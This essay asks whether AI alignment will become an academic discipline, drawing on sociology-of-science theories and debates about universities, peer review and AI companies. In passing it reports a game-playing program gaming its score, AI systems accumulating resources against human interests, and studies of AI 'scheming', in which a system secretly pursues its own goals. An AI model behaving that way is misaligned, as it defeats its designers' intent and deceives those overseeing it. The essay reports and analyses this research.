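# Will AI alignment become an academic discipline? What the sociology of new scientific fields predicts

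## Alignment research and what makes a field a discipline

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or society intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. The field's first organization began in 2000, outside any university. Many alignment researchers now work at the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at nonprofit institutes, in government, or in university departments of computer science and philosophy. People in and around the field disagree about whether alignment should, or will, become an academic discipline with its own doctorates and professorships. Sociologists and historians have studied many earlier attempts to turn fields into disciplines, and their findings give some basis for a forecast.

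### What alignment researchers work on

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described a program that OpenAI had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI trained the program to maximize its score. The program steered its boat into a lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20 percent more on average than human players did. The program worked as trained, but the score was a poor stand-in for what its makers wanted, a fault that researchers call reward misspecification. A related fault, goal misgeneralization, can arise even when the reward is right. During training the system learns some other goal that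 happens to earn the same reward, and the difference shows only in new surroundings.

A boat on fire in a game harms nobody, but *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2025), sets out the usual argument for why similar faults could matter a great deal. As AI systems become more capable, they will carry out longer series of actions without supervision. Some will probably have goals that conflict with human interests, and because resources help with almost any goal, these systems may try to accumulate them at people's expense.

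Much of the practical work is finding ways to train and supervise models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method, people compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict those choices, and further training pushes the first model toward answers the second scores highly. The method is useful because judging an answer is often easier than writing one.

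That advantage shrinks as models come to know more than their judges. Research on supervising such models is called scalable oversight. One proposal is debate, in which a model defends its answer against challenges, often from a copy of itself, and a person who could not have assessed the answer alone decides which side won. Such proposals are hard to test because nobody can grade answers that are beyond every human expert. The researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested a way around this problem in 2021, known as sandwiching. The tester picks a task on which the model does better than its supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor uses the technique to try to get good answers from the model, and the expert grades them. Researchers hope that a technique that works there will also work where no expert exists, but the experiment cannot show that the two situations are alike.

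Alignment research is one part of AI safety, the wider field of preventing harm from AI. AI safety also includes tests for dangerous capabilities, defenses against people who try to trick a model into bad behavior, and proposals for regulation. A company that blocks requests for help with a bioweapon is doing AI safety work, and it would need to block them even if its model always did exactly what the user asked.

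### Where the field's boundary lies

Harding and Kirk-Giannini already call AI safety an academic discipline, but they use the word loosely for any cohesive community of researchers working on one subject. They invite readers who reserve it for fields with departments to say "field" instead. They focus on which research belongs in the field, and they think most AI safety researchers would agree, if asked, that any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI counts. On this view, which they call the Safety Conception, work on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy belongs to the field as much as work on human extinction.

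They argue that, in practice, researchers often apply narrower tests. One limits the field to catastrophic harm from future systems. Their example is the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical work, which explains its purpose by saying that powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilization has faced. Another test admits only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is. That would exclude much of the theoretical work on how advanced systems might come to seek power, which many people regard as the core of alignment.

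Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad conception on two grounds. First, it better explains what existing research has in common, because most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on present models, and small and large harms often share a cause. For example, language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from. Second, they say the broad conception would do more to reduce harm, because a field that admits only catastrophic risks automatically passes over other useful projects and leaves the people who know about them out of policy discussions. One worry is that catastrophic risks would get less attention in a broader field. They reply that work on those risks would still come first wherever it had the most merit, although they suspect that it often would not.

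Harding and Kirk-Giannini's reply depends on their favored scenario, in which the field ranks projects purely by how much harm each can be expected to prevent. In actual fields, reviewers, hiring committees and funders rank projects, and they all prefer work whose quality they can judge. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves note that technical work is much easier to do and assess on existing systems. A broad field with ordinary academic habits could therefore drift toward present systems even if nobody in it had decided that future ones mattered less.

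The two philosophers point out that the boundary affects what researchers read, whom they work with, how they evaluate one another, and which of them governments treat as experts. These effects grow stronger once journals, conferences, funding bodies and departments form along the same boundary. Sociologists call that process institutionalization, in which a field gains lasting posts, journals, degrees and regular funding.

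### A discipline as a job market

In the stricter sense that most sociologists of universities use, a discipline is a field that trains its own PhDs and has university posts reserved for them, usually in its own departments. The sociologist Jerry Jacobs explains in *In Defense of Disciplines* (2014) that disciplines are defined this way because they share a form of organization, but differ so much in their theories and methods that nobody has found an intellectual property common to them all. Astronomy is among the oldest and most admired sciences, yet a college can do without an astronomy department much more easily than a physics department. In 2009, only 119 American colleges and universities offered a bachelor's degree in astronomy or astrophysics, against 812 for physics.

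Jacobs starts from the work of Stephen Turner, a philosopher and sociologist who set out the job-market account in his 2000 chapter *What Are Disciplines? And How Is Interdisciplinarity Different?* Turner argues that a field becomes a discipline when it has an internal labor market. Its departments award PhDs, departments of the same name elsewhere hire from among those PhDs and turn other applicants away, and the people they hire train the next cohort. Turner calls disciplines "cartels that organize markets for the production and employment of students." He warns that closed fields can fossilize, but he also sees a benefit, since people with the same training can judge one another's work reliably. He thinks interdisciplinary programs so often fail because they have no such market, which leaves their survival dependent on other people's decisions.

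Andrew Abbott (2001), in *Chaos of Disciplines*, explains why the system of academic departments is so hard to dislodge once it exists. Nearly every American university has much the same list of departments, so a new PhD in history can apply to history departments across the country, and each department can draw on a national supply of candidates. The departments and the job market sustain each other. A university that replaced its history department with one of its own invention would leave its graduates with nowhere to apply. For the same reason, if one university opened a department of alignment, its PhDs would gain little until a good number of other universities did the same.

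Louis Menand's *The Marketplace of Ideas* (2010) dates the modern academic department to the decades around 1900, along with graduate schools and national associations of professors. *The Market Model and Growth and Decline of Academic Fields* (Brint et al., 2012), following Abbott, adds that departments built around disciplines were an American invention that spread only slowly to Europe and Asia. *The resilience of university departments in the United States* (Cantwell, Grossmann and Lucas, 2021) found that the number of faculty in each department at American research universities changes slowly, even under financial pressure. It also found that administrators decide which units may hire, and the faculty of those units decide whom. A field without a department therefore has no unit of its own to request posts, and people from other fields choose who is hired.

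Jacobs adds two conditions that Turner's account leaves out. A field has to be broad enough for most universities to want it, and it has to keep the support of students, deans and colleagues in other fields. Undergraduates matter more than researchers tend to assume, because universities create posts partly in response to enrollment. Despite its prestige and long federal support, physics has lost its separate department at many colleges because too few students majored in it. For Jacobs, a discipline needs degree-granting departments at a large number of colleges and universities. Turner's test is easier to pass, because a field with a modest number of departments could still have a working job market. Because breadth matters, the dispute over AI safety's boundary has practical consequences. The wide field that Harding and Kirk-Giannini want could attract more students and posts than alignment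 alone, but alignment researchers would have to compete with other groups for those posts.

Most areas of research never become disciplines, and many do well anyway. A specialty is a smaller research area whose members share problems and venues but get their jobs from an existing discipline. Demography, for example, has a scholarly association, respected journals and regular international meetings, but Jacobs found no undergraduate degrees in it and only a handful of doctoral programs. Young demographers mostly look for posts in sociology departments, and sometimes in economics, anthropology or public health. Biochemistry is an intermediate case. In a sample of American colleges and universities, Jacobs counted 147 that offered a degree in the subject, and only about a fifth of these had a separate department for it. At the rest, biochemists had less control over hiring.

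Research centers bring people from several disciplines together around a topic, and large universities often have more centers than departments. When Jacobs wrote, the University of Pennsylvania was opening an institute for translational medicine, which turns laboratory findings into treatments, with more than 800 investigators and a $370 million building. Translational science also had its own journals and scholarly societies, one of which already called it a discipline, but it had no departments or PhD programs. According to Jacobs, centers cannot offer the hiring and stable employment that departments do. *New book — In Defense of Disciplines, by Jerry A. Jacobs* (2014), a summary on the blog Work in Progress, notes that the most successful interdisciplinary areas soon take on the trappings of disciplines anyway, starting with national meetings.

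Many American states forbid practicing a profession such as medicine without a license, but anyone may do research in a discipline such as sociology. When economists began to study the family, the sociologists and anthropologists who had studied it for decades could not go to court to stop them. They could only argue that their own approach was better. A discipline controls academic posts but not who studies its topic, so if alignment became one, computer scientists and AI companies would remain free to work on the same problems.

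### Alignment from 2000 to 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins. The small nonprofit at first aimed to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, but within a few years it had turned to the dangers. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that a system whose objectives do not fully capture human ones will probably end up in catastrophic conflict with them, and that research on the problem should therefore start early. The argument reached a much larger public in 2014 through *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

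Universities and companies took up the subject soon afterward. In 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. It is a research center of the kind described above, and its doctoral students take their degrees in existing departments. That year Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which restated part of the worry as problems that machine-learning researchers could study with ordinary experiments. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit it with setting the field's early technical agenda.

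Surveys from the next few years still described the field as young. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) collected references for what it called an "emerging field," the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) described AI safety as a nascent research community. Workshops on AI safety had become regular events at the large AI conferences, but the field had no conference of its own.

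Alignment methods then entered products through large language models. Paul Christiano and colleagues had published the modern form of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, using simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI applied the method to its language models, including ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Other companies adopted similar methods, and work once done by a few small groups became a routine stage in building a commercial model. In 2026 the field gained its first dedicated journal, the *Alignment Journal*.

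A nonprofit, a book, a university center, a set of commercial techniques and a journal are signs of an active field, but translational science had several of them without becoming a discipline. The questions for alignment are therefore which conditions for a discipline it already meets, and whether meeting the others would change what its researchers work on.

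## Four theories of how new fields form, and what each predicts

The job-market account describes a discipline that already exists. It doesn't explain how a field gets its first posts, when no department has its name and every possible recruit has trained in something else. Four theories try to explain this, each starting from a different cause: blocked careers in a neighboring field, small groups that train students together, organized campaigns by dissatisfied scholars, or control over jobs and reputations. A forecaster would therefore look for different signs in alignment under each theory.

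### Psychology and the crowded physiologists

The sociologists Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, asked why experimental psychology began to grow quickly in Germany in the 1870s, although the ideas behind it were old and available in several countries. Descartes had explained mental life in physiological terms, and in the 1850s the physicist Gustav Fechner used experiments to find laws of sensation. Neither founded a school, but publications on experimental and physiological psychology rose from 69 in the decade to 1876 to 117 in the next and 246 in the one after. Ben-David and Collins concluded that ideas accumulate only where some people make a career of working on them, so they looked at careers.

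Between 1850 and 1864 German universities created 15 chairs of physiology, and soon nearly every university had one. The new professors were close in age and kept their chairs for decades, which blocked promotion for younger physiologists. Between 1873 and 1910 the number of chairs rose only from 19 to 21. Philosophy had about twice as many chairs and added eight in the same period. Among lecturers who qualified in medical faculties in the 1870s, 24 percent stayed at that rank, compared with 14 percent in philosophical faculties. These figures cover whole faculties, so they are only a rough guide to physiology and philosophy.

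Prestige also mattered. Many German scientists of the time looked down on philosophers, who had claimed to learn by reflection what scientists learned by experiment. A physiologist who took a philosophy chair lost standing, which he could recover by bringing laboratory methods into philosophy and presenting the result as a new science. Ben-David and Collins call this role hybridization, in which someone moves from one occupation to another and applies the methods of the old one to the subject matter of the new one.

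Their main example is Wilhelm Wundt, who spent 17 years as a lecturer in physiology. When Hermann von Helmholtz left the physiology chair at Heidelberg in 1871, the university passed Wundt over, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt*. He took a philosophy chair in Zürich in 1874 and another a year later in Leipzig, where he opened the first continuously operating psychological laboratory in 1879. Almost all the first generation of American experimental psychologists studied with him.

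France had similar ideas but no such role. In 1889 Théodule Ribot received the country's first chair of experimental psychology, and a physiologist, Henri Beaunis, opened its first psychological laboratory. Each had only one notable successor. The French researchers were content to remain philosophers, psychiatrists or general intellectuals and had little interest in passing on a common method. About 70 percent of the psychology journals founded in France between 1850 and 1950 closed in that period, compared with 50 percent in the United States and 21 percent in Britain.

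The historian Dorothy Ross disputed the account in the same journal in 1967, and Kurt Danziger later gave other reasons for Wundt's change of field. Mitchell Ash, a historian who cites both, doubts in *Academic Politics in the History of Science* (1980) that the explanation holds for anyone except Wundt. His objection has force, because the other four men on the list of German founders (Franz Brentano, G. E. Müller, Carl Stumpf and Hermann Ebbinghaus) came from philosophy. Ben-David and Collins could answer that they expected young members of a low-status field to borrow methods from a more prestigious one, even if they had never worked in it. But this makes the theory looser, since a shortage of physiology chairs cannot have caused those four to change fields.

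Ash also objects, more importantly for a forecast, that Ben-David and Collins never established whether the new psychologists won academic recognition. Of the 17 assistants Wundt had employed by 1909, only three obtained permanent posts at other German-speaking universities. German experimental psychologists mostly kept competing for chairs of philosophy. The theory explains how a new kind of researcher appeared, but it doesn't fully explain how psychology departments formed.

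The theory predicts that alignment will start to become a discipline where ambitious researchers cannot advance in their own field and a neighboring, lower-status field has posts to fill. The evidence would be the number of candidates per post in computer science, the number of openings in fields such as philosophy or public policy, and whether people who make the move call themselves alignment researchers and train students who do the same.

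Crowding alone would not be enough, because blocked researchers can also leave the university. Sigmund Freud left university research for medical practice, and Ben-David and Collins describe psychoanalysis as his attempt to raise that practice to the level of a science. Psychoanalysis was also a hybrid role, but for decades its followers and German academic psychologists had almost no contact, and their few exchanges were hostile.

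### From a summer course to a specialty

Career pressure may explain why people enter a new area, but a handful of newcomers still have to become a field. In *The development of a scientific specialty*, the sociologist Nicholas Mullins (1972) divided the history of one such group into four stages. This was the phage group, a loose set of physicists and biologists who studied phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, to learn how living things pass on genetic information. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, explains the model and criticizes it at length.

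A field begins as what Mullins calls a paradigm group, two or more established scientists who see a problem in the same new way but may not know one another. Before the phage group formed, biochemists, geneticists and crystallographers were studying the structure and function of large biological molecules, with no particular contact between them.

The group becomes a network when pairs and trios of its members talk regularly, write papers together and take on students. A network needs an early research success, and the more successful networks then agree on a program. Max Delbrück, a German physicist who had emigrated to the United States, and the biologist Salvador Luria made the phage group's first important discoveries. In the early 1940s Delbrück realized that ordinary teaching would not bring in students fast enough to keep up the momentum, so he, Luria and Alfred Hershey set up a summer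 course on phages at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. More than 40 percent of the group were physicists. Turnover was high, and most of the earliest members did not stay.

At the cluster stage, research concentrates in one or a few places, each with some graduate students and at least three PhDs who reinforce one another's interests. Members and outsiders start to use a name for the group, which develops its own culture. Cold Spring Harbor became the focus of the phage cluster because it offered seminars, postdoctoral funds and short-term money as well as the course.

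In the last stage, the specialty, students succeed in their own right and take jobs elsewhere, and the field acquires a "regular process for training and recruitment" into posts that belong to it. Mullins's specialty is therefore stronger than one like demography, and comes close to Turner's job market. The phage group reached this stage. According to the popular history *Blue Skies and Bench Space*, virtually every line of American molecular biologists goes back to Delbrück, Luria or Hershey. The three shared a Nobel Prize in 1969, some 35 years after Delbrück and other physicists first decided to move into biology.

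In Mullins's view, most groups fail. A successful one needs a research program, a person who can organize it, a center where students train, and money. The same year, Mullins and the psychologist Belver Griffith compared several such groups and found similar features: a recognized leader, a geographical center, and a short period of intense activity.

The model relies on hindsight. The name "phage group" came later, so Mullins had to decide afterward who had belonged to it. Chubin (1985), in *Beyond Invisible Colleges*, drew on a bibliography of more than 300 studies and found this difficulty throughout the research on specialties. Specialties have no natural boundary, and their apparent membership depends on the criteria an observer picks. Chubin also repeats the sociologist David Edge's suspicion that a specialty may have done its best work by the time anyone studies it. Alignment researchers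 are still at work, which removes the problem of hindsight. Observers must still choose a boundary, however, and a count that starts from the AI Alignment Forum will include a different set of researchers than one that starts from machine-learning conferences.

Harvey also thinks Mullins misread the case. In Mullins's model, a field moves through its stages as contact between scientists increases. But Delbrück, Leo Szilard and other physicists had decided in 1933 and 1934 that the future of their area lay in biology, and Delbrück went into biology because of that decision. Mullins also didn't try to explain how money and posts reach the people who need them. When he applied the stages to American sociology in 1973, he produced a history of the Chicago school that Harvey considers seriously inaccurate.

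Even so, the stages are useful for checking alignment's progress. High turnover would not count against alignment, since the phage group also lost most of its early members. The critical step is the last one, when graduates of a few strong centers get lasting posts elsewhere as alignment researchers and train their own students. If they instead take jobs where they train nobody, the field will remain a cluster however many people pass through it.

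### New fields as organized movements

Delbrück's plan fits the theory in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005), which argues that new fields form much as political movements do. It defines a scientific/intellectual movement, or SIM, as a collective effort to pursue a research program "in the face of resistance" from other scholars. The core members consciously share the program, which goes against what most of their colleagues regard as good practice. A SIM is political because its success would change who gets posts, money and attention. Researchers whose ideas meet no resistance don't need a movement. Every SIM is temporary, although some leave lasting institutions behind.

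The theory consists of four propositions about when movements arise and succeed.

A SIM is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars have complaints about the main direction of their field. Breaking with the mainstream can end a career, and Frickel and Gross argue that older scholars with secure positions are best placed to take that risk, followed by well-connected younger scholars. One of their examples is ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday life, which grew out of Harold Garfinkel's opposition to Talcott Parsons, then the most influential sociologist in America.

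Success then depends on access to resources. Members need jobs, money, prestige and places to publish, because they have to keep up with teaching and ordinary research while they build the movement. Eventually some must hold secure academic posts. A shortage of jobs can help early on, because blocked careers create dissenters.

A movement also does better if it has access to many micromobilization contexts, which are places such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and departments where its members have sustained contact with possible recruits. These work best when they have ties to graduate programs. The phage course at Cold Spring Harbor is a good example.

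The last proposition is that members have to frame their ideas to fit the concerns of the scholars they want to persuade. This includes appealing to how those scholars see themselves, settling what the movement stands for, telling a story about its origins and setting it apart from rivals.

The theory reached alignment researchers as early as 2014, when Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, interviewed Frickel for its website (*Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*). Frickel said that winning ideas are the ones whose champions organize support for them, and that scientists who trust the best idea to win are largely mistaken. He said opponents organize too, as in the campaign against climate science, which was well organized before the scientists were.

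In the same interview, Frickel said that other scholars had mostly added to the theory without disputing it. Mikaila Arthur had studied how outside social movements change universities, and Tom Waidzunas had extended the theory to expert knowledge produced outside academia. Both additions are relevant to alignment, which began outside universities. John Parker and Ed Hackett had examined the role of emotions in the growth of such movements.

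Frickel also told Muehlhauser that a case study describes one instance in detail and isn't designed to produce knowledge that generalizes. He wanted explicit comparisons between disciplines and countries, and long-run studies of whether new fields come in waves. He saw preliminary signs of waves in the 1930s, with social psychology and criminology, and in the 1970s, with women's studies and African American studies. He said the theory was still under development as a recipe for building fields.

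Some large-scale evidence has appeared since, though it concerns ideas rather than fields. *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science* (Cheng, Smith and colleagues, 2023) identified nearly 60,000 new scientific ideas from the words that expressed them and followed them through 38 million later publications. Ideas spread further when many unconnected authors took them up, when people used them consistently, and when they fit existing research traditions. These are correlations, but they support Frickel and Gross on framing. They also suggest that framing may have a drawback, because a movement exists to disagree with the mainstream but its ideas may spread best when that disagreement is least visible.

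In Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, the philosopher Daniel Little objects that "general theory" is too grand a name for the four propositions, which list conditions that help a movement succeed but contain little about how particular institutions and networks produce that success. Without a mechanism, a forecaster can't tell whether ample funding makes up for weak support among senior scholars. The propositions are only about what is "more likely," so no single failure could refute them. It is also easy to call a movement's framing good after the movement has succeeded.

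Frickel and Gross try to explain how a SIM gains followers, prestige and "some level of institutional stability," and a specialty inside computer science would have all three. Alignment could therefore meet all four conditions and still never become a discipline. Testing the conditions would mean finding out which senior AI researchers criticize the direction of their own field, how many posts and grants are open to alignment researchers, whether the places they recruit from have ties to doctoral programs, and whether reviewers outside the field find their problems interesting.

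### Who controls the standards

Frickel and Gross treat money as a resource regardless of who provides it, but Richard Whitley, a sociologist of science at Manchester Business School, gave reasons to consider the provider. His book *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984) compares established fields, including physics, chemistry, economics and management studies. Whitley treats each science as a way of organizing work in which researchers try to build reputations among their colleagues. In a strong field, those reputations determine who gets jobs and funding.

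Whitley argues that fields differ mainly in task uncertainty and mutual dependence. Task uncertainty is the degree to which researchers cannot predict how their work will turn out or what it will mean to others. It is partly technical, when methods give results that are hard to reproduce or interpret, and partly strategic, when colleagues disagree about which problems matter. Mutual dependence is the degree to which researchers need one another. They may need each other's results and techniques to do their own work, and they may need to convince the whole field that their problem is important before they can win a reputation.

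Physics after 1945 combines low uncertainty with high dependence. A physicist has to use accepted methods and persuade other physicists, because only they can confer a reputation. Management studies has high uncertainty and low dependence, a type Whitley calls a fragmented adhocracy. Researchers choose their own problems and methods, their findings are hard to compare, and people outside the field feel entitled to judge the work.

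Outside employers push a field toward that end. If a researcher's job, salary and equipment come from an organization with its own goals, the approval of colleagues elsewhere matters less, so the researcher can ignore their standards or work on problems they think unimportant with little personal risk. Different employers want different things, so the field has several audiences and no agreed priorities. Where methods are also uncertain, colleagues cannot easily show that a piece of work is bad, and the employer's opinion of it tends to prevail. Such a field may be large and well paid and still have weak control over what counts as good work.

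In 1989, Claude Banville and Maurice Landry applied the scheme to management information systems, the study of how organizations use computers. They classed the field as a fragmented adhocracy and argued that its members should stop treating this as a failure to become a proper discipline. The field is a useful comparison for alignment, which also draws on computing and has a large industry as an audience.

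The scheme is better at describing fields than at explaining how they begin. There is no agreed measure of task uncertainty, and the direction of cause can be unclear, because a field with loose standards may find outside employers easier to satisfy than university committees. Engineering also fits the scheme poorly, since most engineers work for companies, yet the field has firm technical standards. This is probably because the companies accept the profession's own training and tests as proof of competence, so whose judgment the payer relies on matters more than who pays researchers.

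On Whitley's theory, alignment researchers would have weak control over their field's standards if they could not agree on what counts as progress and most of them worked for AI companies that judged the work by company criteria. New departments alone would not fix this. Signs of stronger control would be alignment papers building on one another's methods, researchers in different organizations ranking problems alike, and companies hiring and promoting people according to their reputation among alignment researchers elsewhere.

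### What to look for

The four theories can give conflicting answers about the same field. Company money helps a movement recruit, so Frickel and Gross would count it in alignment's favor, while Whitley would see it as a threat to the field's control over its standards. Plentiful company jobs would relieve the career pressure that, according to Ben-David and Collins, drives people to create new academic roles. Mullins's last stage requires people to train the next generation, and few will be left to do that if company jobs absorb most graduates.

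| Theory | Condition for a new field | What to look for in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and Collins | Researchers cannot advance in a crowded, prestigious field, and a neighboring field of lower standing has open posts | People who move into such posts, call themselves alignment researchers and train students who do the same |
| Mullins | A small group has a program, an organizer, a training center and money, and its students later spread out | Graduates of a few centers who win lasting posts elsewhere and train their own students |
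| Frickel and Gross | High-status insiders complain, and the movement has resources, places to recruit and a message that fits its audience | Criticism from senior AI researchers; posts, grants and journals; recruiting grounds with ties to doctoral programs; interest from outside reviewers |
| Whitley | Researchers agree on problems and methods, need one another's approval, and work for employers who respect it | Agreement on what counts as progress; companies that hire and promote by reputation among alignment researchers |

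## The case for making alignment a discipline

The four theories describe how a field wins posts and followers, but they don't address whether alignment researchers should want these. People who argue for moving alignment into universities rarely ask for separate departments. They want more people working on the problem, better criticism of the results, researchers who don't work for AI companies, and findings that build on one another. A discipline is one way to get these things. For each argument, it therefore matters whether universities would provide the benefit and whether alignment would need its own PhDs and posts to get it.

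### How many academics could help

In 2017 the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on how to make AI safe. Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, objected in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that such figures left out academics whose research on other topics would help with alignment.

Leech compared the 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists who worked on AI with the much smaller group who worked on alignment deliberately, at places such as MIRI and the safety teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Only 94 people had posted on the AI Alignment Forum since late 2018, and a survey of the 2019 literature covered about 110 researchers.

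To estimate how much of the large group's work was relevant, Leech used the formula (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL). C is the share of research that tries to make AI more capable, and S is the share that tries to make present systems safe. CS is the part of capabilities research that also helps with present safety, and SL is the part of present safety research that will also help with far more advanced systems. Leech then counted academic work as 80 percent less effective than work aimed directly at alignment, and still concluded that the two groups' contributions were at least of the same order of magnitude. At that discount, it takes only 550 academics, about two-thirds of one percent of the 84,000, to equal 110 dedicated researchers.

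SL multiplies both halves of the formula, so if safety work on present systems is no help with far more advanced ones, the academic contribution is zero however many professors there are. Leech acknowledged this and had little confidence in the exact numbers. A commenter posting as Buck replied that alignment "probably requires really focused attention," and credited the small group with about 70 percent of the value produced so far. By that estimate, people who were not trying to solve the problem still produced about 30 percent. Another commenter compared the argument to saying that because so many academics study animals, animal welfare is not neglected.

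Universities have many senior researchers who can train beginners, whereas the small group was short of them. This may be the best reason to involve universities, but Leech left it out of the model. Professors also influence policy, teach hundreds of students and can apply for government grants. Buck doubted that the supervision was worth much, because most academic advisers had few good ideas about the long-term problem.

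Some later evidence bears on Leech's assumptions about whether present work will carry over and whether academics want to do it. Of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2023 and early 2024, seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Expert opinion can't settle whether present work will carry over, but it suggests that SL is well above zero. As for academic interest, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher, who calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. A reader's comment under the article says that a £15 million grant program from the UK's AI Security Institute could pay for only half the projects it wanted to support.

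The number of academics is a less reliable guide to what universities can do than it was in 2020. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer, and outsiders have limited access to the finished models. Much alignment research requires neither training a leading model nor full access to one, since academics can experiment on smaller models whose inner workings are public, but a headcount doesn't distinguish this research from work that needs those resources.

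Leech's argument supports bringing alignment into computer science more clearly than making it a separate discipline. Leech did want "a large, credible academic field of alignment," partly because it might draw people away from making AI more capable. But if such a field hired only its own PhDs, as disciplines in Turner's sense do, most of the 84,000 would be ineligible for its jobs. They would work on alignment only if alignment papers also counted toward careers in their own departments. Hiring records and conference programs can show whether those papers count.

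### Errors that a small community misses

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, thinks alignment researchers outside universities and companies publish too little where others can check their work. According to Transformer, he wrote a 2023 post on the discussion site LessWrong listing the reasons such researchers gave for not submitting papers to machine-learning conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write the papers, and were too busy.

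Krueger answered that people these researchers had never met might have useful expertise, and that machine-learning researchers were taking safety more seriously as models improved. Krueger added that researchers who could not write a conference paper could learn, or hire someone who could. Krueger saw being too busy to publish as a problem of incentives, and suggested that funders might have to make grants conditional on work that outsiders could read. Without accusing anyone of bad motives, Krueger also offered the more cynical explanation that researchers who do not publish formally face less competition from more skilled people, who might show that their work is wrong or obsolete.

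There is some evidence that the community misses things. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability tend to rediscover existing methods. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how neural networks compute their answers. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming," in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when scientists read too much into what their animals did. They also noted that a small set of overlapping authors had written most of the scheming papers.

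Insiders share the concern. When the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made, insularity and too much reliance on theoretical argument were among the most common answers. The sample was only 17 people and included nobody from MIRI, an organization several of them criticized. But all 17 took the idea that AI might threaten human survival at least somewhat seriously, so the critics were not dismissing the whole field.

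Defenders of publishing on forums reply that writing for conferences can cut some researchers' output by half or more, especially if the need to please reviewers changes what they work on. Forum readers comment publicly within days, while journal reviews are private and take months. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and compared that delay in frontier AI to a three-year delay in other fields. Peer review in computer science has also suffered from reviewers passing papers to ChatGPT, which became so common that ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, publicly condemned it.

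The gap that Krueger described may also have narrowed. The same reader commented at Transformer that most participants in MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, now publish at a main conference. If so, alignment researchers can get outside review without a discipline of their own.

A separate discipline could even reduce outside scrutiny. Krueger wanted alignment researchers to face readers who did not already agree with them, but a field's journals and hiring committees consist of people from the field. The *Alignment Journal* can offer reviewers who understand the problem, but in a small community many of them will know the authors. Turner's point that people with the same training can judge one another's work reliably holds only when the group is large enough for a reviewer to know the subject without knowing the author. Demography manages this as a specialty,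 partly because demographers also have to satisfy sociologists and economists.

The argument therefore depends on finding reviewers who are both competent and independent. Replications could test this by showing whether papers that passed outside review hold up better than forum posts on the same subjects. Conference acceptance records would also show whether reviewers reject alignment papers because the work is weak or because the problem seems strange.

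### Freedom to criticize AI companies

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, another University of Montreal professor, whose research helped make modern AI possible, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He grants that they have good reasons to stay, since company staff have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of getting the next model ready for sale. He thinks company leaders, too, act under pressure from shareholders and rivals.

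Employment also affects what researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers for unflattering implications. The employee said that most of their comments concerned how a paper would look, and that researchers avoided projects they expected the company to block. Another former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers.

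Bengio's alternative is LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. At its launch, LawZero (2025) promised an environment that would put safety ahead of commercial imperatives. The governments of Canada and Germany have given it CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Others have left companies for nonprofits. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains leaving Anthropic for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, by arguing that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

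Neither Bengio nor Benton recommends a university, even though Bengio works at one. One reason is probably cost. Adam Gleave, who founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science is not structured to support research on the scale of the leading companies. A nonprofit with government money can pay engineers more and buy more computing power than a university department can.

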